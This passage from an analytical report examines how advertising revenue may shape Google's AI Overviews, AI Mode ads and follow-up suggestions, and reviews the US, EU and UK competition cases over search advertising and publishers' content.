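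*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people learned to ignore ads because of irrelevant ads and ads that led to bad pages, an effect it calls "ads blindness". Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile results pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They call the idea that more ads bring in more money "misguided" in the long run.

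This reply doesn't depend on competition, because people can keep using Google and stop clicking on its ads. But it gives Google a reason to avoid bad ads, not bad answers. Evidence from Google's US monopoly trial suggests that Google loses little revenue when its results get worse. In a 2020 test lasting about three months, Google made its results worse by an amount it considered equivalent to losing twice the information in Wikipedia, and search revenue fell by less than 1 percent. However, a Google witness warned that a larger decline in quality might drive away far more people, and three months is a short time to change a habit. People also now have chatbots as an alternative.

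### Whether a commercial question gets an AI answer

If Google considered only searchers, it would show an AI Overview whenever a summary helped more than the ordinary results. It would probably show one to someone comparing heat pumps but not to someone who typed "buy AA batteries". If it considered only revenue, it would withhold overviews that reduced profitable clicks and add them where they brought in more searches or more valuable ads.

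Overviews usually appear much less often when people are ready to buy. Spiegel Research Center's *Google AI Overviews Decoded* describes a Northwestern University student's test of 160 queries, in which no transactional search produced an overview. BrightEdge, which sells search software, also reports that overviews are much more common for informational queries than for commercial ones. But *AI Overviews by query intent*, by Peec AI, which tracks brands in AI answers, reports almost no difference.

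| Who measured | Informational searches with an overview | Commercial research | Ready to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | 53% | – | 6% |
| Seer Interactive | 36% | – | 5% |
| Spiegel Research Center | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| BrightEdge | Over 85% | Under 20% | – |
| Peec AI | – | 88.5% | – |

The choice of searches explains much of the disagreement. Peec AI found overviews on 87 percent of all its 500,000 prompts, compared with 42 percent of the searches people made in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so Peec AI's prompts were evidently not typical searches. The Northwestern test seems to have included only about 40 queries of each type, so the true rate could be 5 or 6 percent even where it found no overviews.

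The Spiegel Research Center suggests that Google keeps traditional results for searches it can make money from. But a company that ignored revenue would also show few AI Overviews on shopping searches, because someone who wants batteries needs a shop rather than a summary. That person is also likely to click on an ad, so a low rate of overviews on that search would fit either explanation.

The wording of a search alone can produce a low rate of overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* tested 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found overviews on 64.7 percent of questions but only 9.5 percent of other searches. The rate was 3.4 percent for two-word searches and 58.1 percent for those of six or more words. Google had little ad revenue to protect on these searches, since two thirds were about sports and entertainment and only about 2 percent of the pages with an overview had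 ads. Chapekis and colleagues found the same relationship between wording and overviews in browsing data.

In the trending sample, overviews appeared for 14.6 percent of shopping searches, about the same as the overall rate of 13.7 percent. The rate for beauty and fashion, a field with many advertisers, was only 3.5 percent. This is weak evidence that advertising affects when overviews appear, because it is based on five overviews in 142 searches, and a category made up mostly of two-word names would have a similar rate.

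The trend over time is also evidence against a simple policy of protecting revenue. In March 2025, 8.69 percent of the searches that produced an overview were commercial, up from 6.28 percent in January, according to Search Engine Land. In the later Semrush study, overviews kept spreading across commercial research, but not across searches by people ready to buy. The increase was largest in finance, at 231 percent in six months. Yudina and Skopec report that in nearly every industry, overviews were most common on the most expensive quarter or so of keywords. Finance keywords with an overview cost advertisers an average of $4.84 a click, compared with $2.14 for those without.

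If Google were withholding overviews to protect its most valuable clicks, expensive keywords should have had fewer overviews. But people may also need the most help with these searches, such as when choosing a degree course or a credit card. In six industries, including games and telecoms, keywords with overviews were cheaper on average. If pages with overviews earn as much as they would without them, as Google's Shashi Thakur said in 2025, Google had no reason to withhold overviews.

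Revenue may even give Google a reason to show more overviews. In May 2025 Google said that in its biggest markets, including the US and India, overviews had increased use of Google by more than 10 percent for the kinds of search that show them. It said commercial searches were growing too. Agarwal and Sen found no clear increase in searching, but their margin of error was too wide to rule out a 10 percent increase.

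A better test would track the same searches as the price of a click changed. Advertisers presumably bid more for flower searches before Valentine's Day, but people's need for a summary of which flowers last longest stays about the same. If overviews on those searches became rarer every February and returned in March, revenue would be the more likely explanation. The seasonal evidence so far suggests the opposite. Yudina and Skopec report that pages with both ads and overviews became much more common in September 2025 and remained so through the holiday shopping season. However, advertisers may have bought ads on more searches at that time of year.

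### How much room ads take

An ad serves the searcher if it is at least as useful as whatever it displaces. A company interested only in immediate revenue would keep adding ads until one more would not increase its revenue. Google has published no experiment on the number of ads in AI answers, so the best recent evidence comes from a different kind of search.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports an experiment on the number of ads in a large Android app store in an Asian country. The store normally showed one ad above its organic results. For 66 days from September 2023, it randomly assigned about 5 million people to see between one and six ads. Advertisers competed in an auction similar to Google's but paid only when someone installed their app.

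| Ads above the results | Revenue per user | Installs per user | Share of users searching on an average day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | +16% | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 4 | +30% | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 6 | +43% | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |

With six ads instead of one, the store earned 43 percent more, but people installed 5 percent fewer apps and were 2.2 percent less likely to search on a given day. They also made 3.3 percent more searches. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan think people searched more because they couldn't find the right app near the top and had to try again. Since more searching can also mean worse results, this is a reason for caution about Google's claim that people search more because they are happier with overviews.

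Advertisers as a group must have bought more installs or paid more for each one. Extra ads gave more companies a chance to appear, but they could hurt the company in the top spot. On searches where ads rarely led to an install, people seemed less likely to choose the top ad when more ads surrounded it. For those searches, the extra ads earned the store nothing on average, and it lost money when there were three or four ads. Nearly all the benefit came from searches where people often installed advertised apps.

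The researchers then built software that chose the number of ads for each search based on recent results. Over 22 days, it showed an average of 3.1 ads per search. The store earned about as much as it did from people who always saw five ads, and users installed about 3 percent more apps. Choosing the number search by search can reduce the conflict between users' interests and revenue but not remove it, because somebody still has to decide how much extra revenue is worth a lost install.

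The general pattern probably applies to Google's ordinary results page, where ads also push organic results down, but the effects may differ in size. Google's page often has several ads already, so adding another differs from going from one to two, and Google normally gets paid for a click whether or not the person buys anything. An earlier search engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang cut the average number of ads above the organic results from 1 to 0.83. According to Rashid and Yoganarasimhan's summary, ad revenue fell but clicks did not change significantly. This change in the number of ads was much smaller, so the experiment might have missed a modest effect on users.

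The results are even harder to apply to AI Mode. An ad in the middle of a list of recommendations may take the place of an unpaid product, while an ad below a finished answer displaces very little. The app store experiment was also shorter than most of Google's tests of ads blindness. Search use kept falling during the experiment among people who saw at least four ads, so the long-term effect may be larger than the table suggests.

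### Which follow-up questions Google suggests

Someone who asks AI Mode about a green pool might next want to know whether the water is safe to swim in or which vacuum to buy. AI Mode could reasonably suggest either question. A system designed only to help the searcher would suggest whichever was more likely to be useful, while one designed for revenue would favour the one about vacuums.

The same question often serves both purposes. For example, AI Mode asked Barry Schwartz which kind of phone he currently used, and his answer could help it recommend a new phone and help Google choose an ad.

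In July 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Follow Up Questions With Suggestions* (2025) reported that AI Mode was suggesting follow-ups and noted that suggestions also bring Google more searches. By February 2026, Google was testing suggested searches at the bottom of some answers, not necessarily worded as questions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Follow Up Search Suggestions* (2026).

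Google has also made it easier to move from an overview to AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) reported that, since January 2026, a person who expands an overview and asks a follow-up question goes straight to AI Mode. Google said people liked this in its tests. The change could cost Google money in the short run, since AI Mode earns less per search, unless people would not have asked the follow-up otherwise.

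There is no public evidence that Google uses ad revenue to choose suggestions in AI Mode. Bhawalkar and colleagues mention a Google policy against doing so for ordinary suggested searches, but it is unclear whether that policy also covers AI Mode. The practice is feasible, as Perplexity, a rival AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions.

Google's "Related search for content" product lets publishers consider revenue when choosing suggested searches. It places search terms on a publisher's page, such as an article about things to do in Barcelona. A reader who clicks on one sees a results page with search ads, which Google says can bring the publisher "incremental revenue". In its setup advice, Google tells publishers to wait a few days before judging how well it works, to give the model time to "optimize performance". Google's policies still require publishers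 to put the user's experience first.

In the auction that Bhawalkar and colleagues propose, value means value to advertisers, so even a system designed to maximize it might not choose the best question for the user. Someone with sore knees might be best served by the question "Do I need new running shoes at all?", but no shoe seller would pay for it. Bhawalkar and colleagues urge the "utmost care" in letting advertisers steer a conversation.

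Outsiders could look for this kind of influence by comparing countries. Google introduced ads in AI Mode in Australia on 28 October 2026 but doesn't seem to have done so yet in the UK. A researcher could compare the follow-ups suggested for the same questions in both countries before and after that date. If the Australian suggestions had shifted towards products while the British ones stayed the same, advertising would be a plausible cause. The comparison requires records from before the Australian launch. If nobody kept any, researchers could collect them before Google's planned UK launch instead.

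## Competition cases over search advertising and AI answers

Google risks losing business when it designs AI answers to suit itself, but only if searchers and advertisers can go elsewhere. In August 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in ordinary search. The same court has since ordered Google to help AI companies compete with it, but dismissed publishers' claims over AI Overviews. UK regulators have done more for publishers than the US court has.

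### The US ruling of 2024

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and many other states followed. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits a company from keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but not from winning one just by having the better product.

Google broke the law through contracts that paid Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make it the default search engine. The payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and half of all US searches went through the defaults they secured, according to Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025 for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Google's share of US searches grew from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020.

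Advertising helped sustain Google's search monopoly. More searchers attracted more advertisers, and Google could spend the advertisers' money on better results and more default placements. Its rivals got too few searches to improve as quickly.

Mehta found monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with it, but not in the wider market for search ads, which includes Shopping ads. Retailers can buy similar product ads from Amazon, for instance. This limits how far the ruling applies to AI answers, where many ads are product listings. The four phone ads in Barry Schwartz's AI Mode conversation would probably fall outside the market for text ads.

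### How the court treated AI companies

No witness at the 2023 trial said that AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines. At Mehta's 2025 hearings on remedies, the first witness put that threat at the center of the case. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

Mehta concluded that AI companies should benefit from the remedies. Chatbots and search engines don't do all the same things, but both answer a broad range of questions, so a chatbot could take searches away from Google. He also wanted to stop Google from using its old tactics to win the same dominance in AI.

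But the AI companies' success also made Mehta more cautious about restricting Google. The Justice Department had asked him to ban payments for defaults. He agreed that a ban could open the market, but worried about its effect on the companies Google pays. Apple might keep Google as the default anyway, which would save Google billions of dollars. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. Because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, Mehta hoped Google would not just outbid a rival that had a better product. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

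Mehta also found that AI Overviews had "potentially strengthened" Google's position. A Google executive had conceded that US searches rose 1.5 to 2 percent after overviews appeared. The 10 percent increase Google reports covers only the kinds of search that display overviews, and neither figure shows that overviews caused the increase.

Mehta found that people rarely used chatbots for commercial questions, although he expected AI companies to pursue such questions. This part of his analysis has dated, since OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT.

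### What the remedies change

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 and last for six years. The table shows the court's decisions on the proposals most relevant to ads and AI answers.

| Proposal | Decision | Terms or main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit default deals | Adopted | One year at most, with partners free to promote rivals; covers Google's AI products too |
| Ban payments for defaults | Refused | Risk of harm to phone makers, browsers and consumers |
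| Share search data with rivals | Partly adopted | AI companies can qualify, but Google keeps its ads data |
| Supply search results and text ads to rivals | Adopted | Five-year licences, mostly on ordinary commercial terms |
| Report changes to the text ad auction | Adopted | Covers significant changes, but not experiments |
| Restore a strict exact match | Refused | Too little evidence that advertisers still need it |
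| Give advertisers data on each ad placement | Refused | No convincing evidence that it would increase competition |
| Let publishers opt out of individual Google products | Refused | Unrelated to the illegal contracts |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give approved rivals a list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited each one. Google must also share the data on how people use Search that it uses to build two of its ranking systems. In the first year, rivals can use Google's search results for up to 40 percent of their US searches, and the limit then falls. Google must supply organic results and extras such as maps and images, but it doesn't have to supply AI Overviews, so an AI company could use Google's links but would have to write its own answers.

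In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 5 December, the court explained who qualifies. An AI product counts if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. Each company must also show every year that it still plans to compete. Mehta said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no trouble doing so.

Advertisers mainly gain information about the auction. After Google's hidden price increases, the court ordered it to report significant changes to its text ad auction, but exempted experiments. That exemption could matter in AI Mode, where Google is still testing formats. If the reporting requirement applies there at all, Google could test a new way of pricing text ads and report it only once it became permanent.

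Advertisers might have gained more from the proposals that Mehta refused. He had found that in 2014 Google removed the option to avoid looser keyword matching, which brought more bidders into each auction and raised prices. But by 2025 the plaintiffs' only evidence that a strict option would still be useful was an expert witness's testimony, and Google argued that automated bidding had made it largely unnecessary. A setting that required identical wording could now keep an advertiser's exact match keywords out of nearly all AI Mode conversations.

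The judgment also does little to restrict how Google arranges its pages. Mehta rejected a proposed ban on Google favouring its own products, so Google can keep putting AI answers above other websites and placing existing advertisers' ads inside those answers.

### The appeals and the delay in sharing data

Google filed its main appeal brief on 22 May 2026, arguing that Apple chose Google's search engine because it was the best and that no evidence shows Apple would have chosen a rival without the contracts. If it loses that argument, Google still wants AI companies excluded from the shared data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports Google's argument that the AI companies' products did not exist in the period the case covered and are succeeding without Google's help.

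The argument has some force, because a remedy should address harm that the illegal conduct caused, and Google's contracts can't have held back products that nobody had yet launched. In reply, Mehta relies on the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which a court extended remedies to newer technologies that could threaten the same monopoly. If remedies could help only the kinds of company that existed at the time of the offence, they would often come too late to restore competition.

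In July, the government and the states defended the ruling and asked the appeals court to consider a ban on payments for defaults (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Several rivals and academics supported them in August, calling the remedies "relatively modest" and saying Google could still dominate both search and AI (Koenig, 2026, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*). Google filed its last brief on 19 October. The states replied that without a ban, Google could use the gains from its illegal conduct to buy the next round of defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

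Putting the remedies into practice has been slow. By late May 2026 Google had not had to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for approving rivals. A five-member Technical Committee advises on these questions. Mehta appointed its first three members in January, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Status Report* (2026).

Much of the argument since then has been about the committee itself. In May the two sides disagreed over how much Google could see of what other companies tell the committee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 20 May. In June Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee, May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. Another *Joint Status Report* (2026), from August, shows the two sides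 still negotiating over whether the committee's staff could be forced to testify. Google's results for AI Mode in the first half of 2026 therefore provide almost no evidence about whether data sharing works.

### The publishers' theory

The publishers' cases are about how Google gets the material for its AI answers. At the time they sued, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up some or all of their visibility in ordinary search. The publishers argue that none of them could realistically do this, so Google got their work for free, and that in a competitive market it would have to pay.

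Suppose a hypothetical site gets 90,000 visits a month from Google and 10,000 from a smaller search engine. If AI Overviews reduce its Google visits by 16 percent, it loses 14,400 a month. It would lose all 90,000 by leaving Google, so it stays and lets Google use its pages.

This doesn't yet show that Google's dominance is the problem, because the site would also stay on the smaller engine if that engine took 16 percent of its visits. It would lose 1,600 visits by staying and 10,000 by leaving. The difference is that some readers would look for the site on Google if it left the smaller engine, but few would look elsewhere if it left Google. If searchers could easily switch, search engines would also have a reason to pay for good sources. The publishers' theory therefore depends on searchers being reluctant to leave Google, and Mehta's 2024 findings support that assumption.

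Mehta accepted much of this description in his 2025 opinion on remedies, writing that publishers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". A Google executive also testified that some people at the company thought its search features reduce clicks on other websites. But Mehta refused to order an opt-out because no publisher had testified and the illegal contracts were with companies like Apple.

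### The Penske and Chegg cases

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg sued Google separately in 2025. Penske said about a fifth of the Google searches that linked to its sites also showed an overview, according to TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. It also said that by the end of 2024 its affiliate revenue from search had fallen more than a third from its peak. Overviews had been a default part of US search for only about seven months by then, so they may not explain the whole fall.

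Both companies accused Google of reciprocal dealing, in which a company with market power makes one transaction conditional on another. They said Google "sold" them search traffic only if they supplied content for its AI. Google replied that it had never promised them any traffic and had no obligation to list their pages on the terms they preferred.

Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and the publishers had shown only that they expected visits in return for letting Google read their pages. Penske argued that years of dealing with Google amounted to an implied agreement, but Mehta answered that even an implied agreement needs terms such as a price or quantity, according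 to Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*. He had dismissed a similar case from two local news publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, earlier that year.

The publishers also failed to show convincingly that Google was using its search monopoly to gain an unfair advantage in digital publishing, according to Engadget's *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*.

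In his ruling, Mehta wrote that he did not take the alleged harm lightly, but that it was up to legislators to decide how the law should respond. The ruling also shows a weakness in applying this kind of claim to Google, whose dominance makes an agreement hard to prove. A company that negotiates with its suppliers leaves evidence of an agreement, but publishers need Google so much that they find its terms hard to refuse, and it can collect their pages automatically without negotiating.

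Jason Kint of Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade association, complained that publishers had now failed both in the government's case and in their own, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*. Penske may refile its lawsuit, though a new version would have to address Google's new opt-out switch for AI answers. The switch weakens any claim that publishers are still forced to take part, but not a claim about the years before it existed.

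### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses their work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Google Search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI, and whether privileged access to this material disadvantages competing AI developers.

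Opening an investigation doesn't require Google to change anything, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing one. If it finds an infringement, it can order Google to end the practice and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. It could instead accept binding commitments from Google.

The argument that defeated Penske might not help Google in the European Commission's investigation. EU law prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair trading terms, so the Commission wouldn't need to prove that publishers had agreed to a bargain. It would still have to show that the terms were unfair, and Google has a better defence now, with its new switch, than it had when the investigation began.

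In a separate decision on 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share search data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted final decision requiring Google to implement measures*. PPC Land reports that Google had wanted to exclude AI chatbots, limit access to three years and use a privacy method that removed almost all rare searches, but the Commission rejected all three. Rare searches matter to AI companies because people ask chatbots long and unusual questions. The Commission also based the price on what sharing costs Google rather than on what Google thinks the data is worth.

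### The UK's measures

In October 2025 the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, a legal category for companies with lasting market power. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. It allows the CMA to impose specific requirements on Google without first proving that the company has broken the law, and to fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking those requirements.

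In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers while staying in ordinary search. Google would also have to credit its sources properly. The CMA has since required Google to give publishers these controls, with a deadline of March 2027 for controls over individual pages.

The requirement gives publishers the choice that Mehta refused to order, but it doesn't guarantee them visits or payment, since the overview stays on the page. Agarwal and Sen suggest that regulators also consider how prominently Google shows links to its sources. They think Google's prominent placement of its own answers may concern competition regulators, but say their results don't establish that Google broke competition law.

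### Whether lower revenue shows competitive pressure

Google told investors that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. That could be a sign that competition is working, because Google would have little reason to replace a results page with an answer that earns less unless it feared losing searchers to ChatGPT.

Other evidence supports this view. Cue told the court that AI companies, unlike existing search engines, had a real chance of competing to be Safari's default. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that AI disrupted Google's main business while the court was still considering remedies. If so, searchers have benefited from competition that arose without a court order.

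But a dominant company might also accept lower revenue for a while to keep new competitors out. Some of the gap may reflect how little Google had begun to sell ads in AI Mode. Revenue per search also differs from the price advertisers pay. If rivals were competing hard for Google's advertisers, the price of a click would be more likely to fall, or advertisers would get better terms. But the average price per click kept rising, and advertisers who had relied on exact and phrase match lost their main way of keeping their ads out of AI answers.

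### Whether moving advertisers by default shows lasting power

The opposing view is that Google's existing advertisers give it an advantage. A new competitor has to persuade each company to open an account, write ads and set a budget, whereas Google can make existing campaigns eligible for AI answers without asking the advertisers.

Having more advertisers could be worth a lot in an auction. Suppose five advertisers value a click on an ad for a certain question at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and a simple second-price auction sells one place. With all five bidding, Google gets $4 a click. A new competitor that has signed up only two of the five at random gets $2 on average. Even if its answer is just as good and attracts as many clicks, it earns half as much, so it has less to spend on improving its product or paying for defaults. Mehta described the same advantage in ordinary search.

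Google can also still pay to be the default for both search and AI, as Sumit Sharma notes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (2026). Soon after the final judgment, Apple signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use Gemini in Siri. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that Mehta overestimated the AI companies, since none had as many customers as Google, which was adding AI to all its products.

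But advertisers can use Google and ChatGPT at the same time. Mehta found that they divide their spending among search engines roughly in line with each one's share of searches, so if ChatGPT won a large share of commercial questions, advertisers would probably move spending to it. Google's existing advertisers therefore give it a head start that would last only as long as searchers stayed. OpenAI had a large lead among chatbots, with about 85 percent of US use in December 2024 by its own calculation.

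Advertisers' only sure way to keep their ads out of AI answers is to stop buying Google Search ads, which strengthens the argument that Google's market power is lasting. Publishers faced a similar choice until Google gave them a way to opt out. None of the cases described here challenges the lack of an opt-out for advertisers.

Both views can be right because they concern different customers. Google may be under pressure to keep its users while still having considerable power over the advertisers that want to reach them. AI Mode's lower revenue is weak evidence about that power because it could result from competition, deliberate investment or having few ads to show.

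A price increase would be a better test. Suppose Google sells 1,000 clicks in AI Mode at $1 each and raises the price by 10 percent. It makes more money unless it loses at least 91 of those clicks. If it lost 200 and the advertisers spent the money on ChatGPT instead, they would evidently have a good alternative. If it lost 20, they probably wouldn't. Mehta found that Google had raised text ad prices without fear of losing advertisers. Once Google starts reporting its auction changes, the Technical Committee could check whether that is still true by comparing the dates of those changes with what advertisers spend elsewhere.
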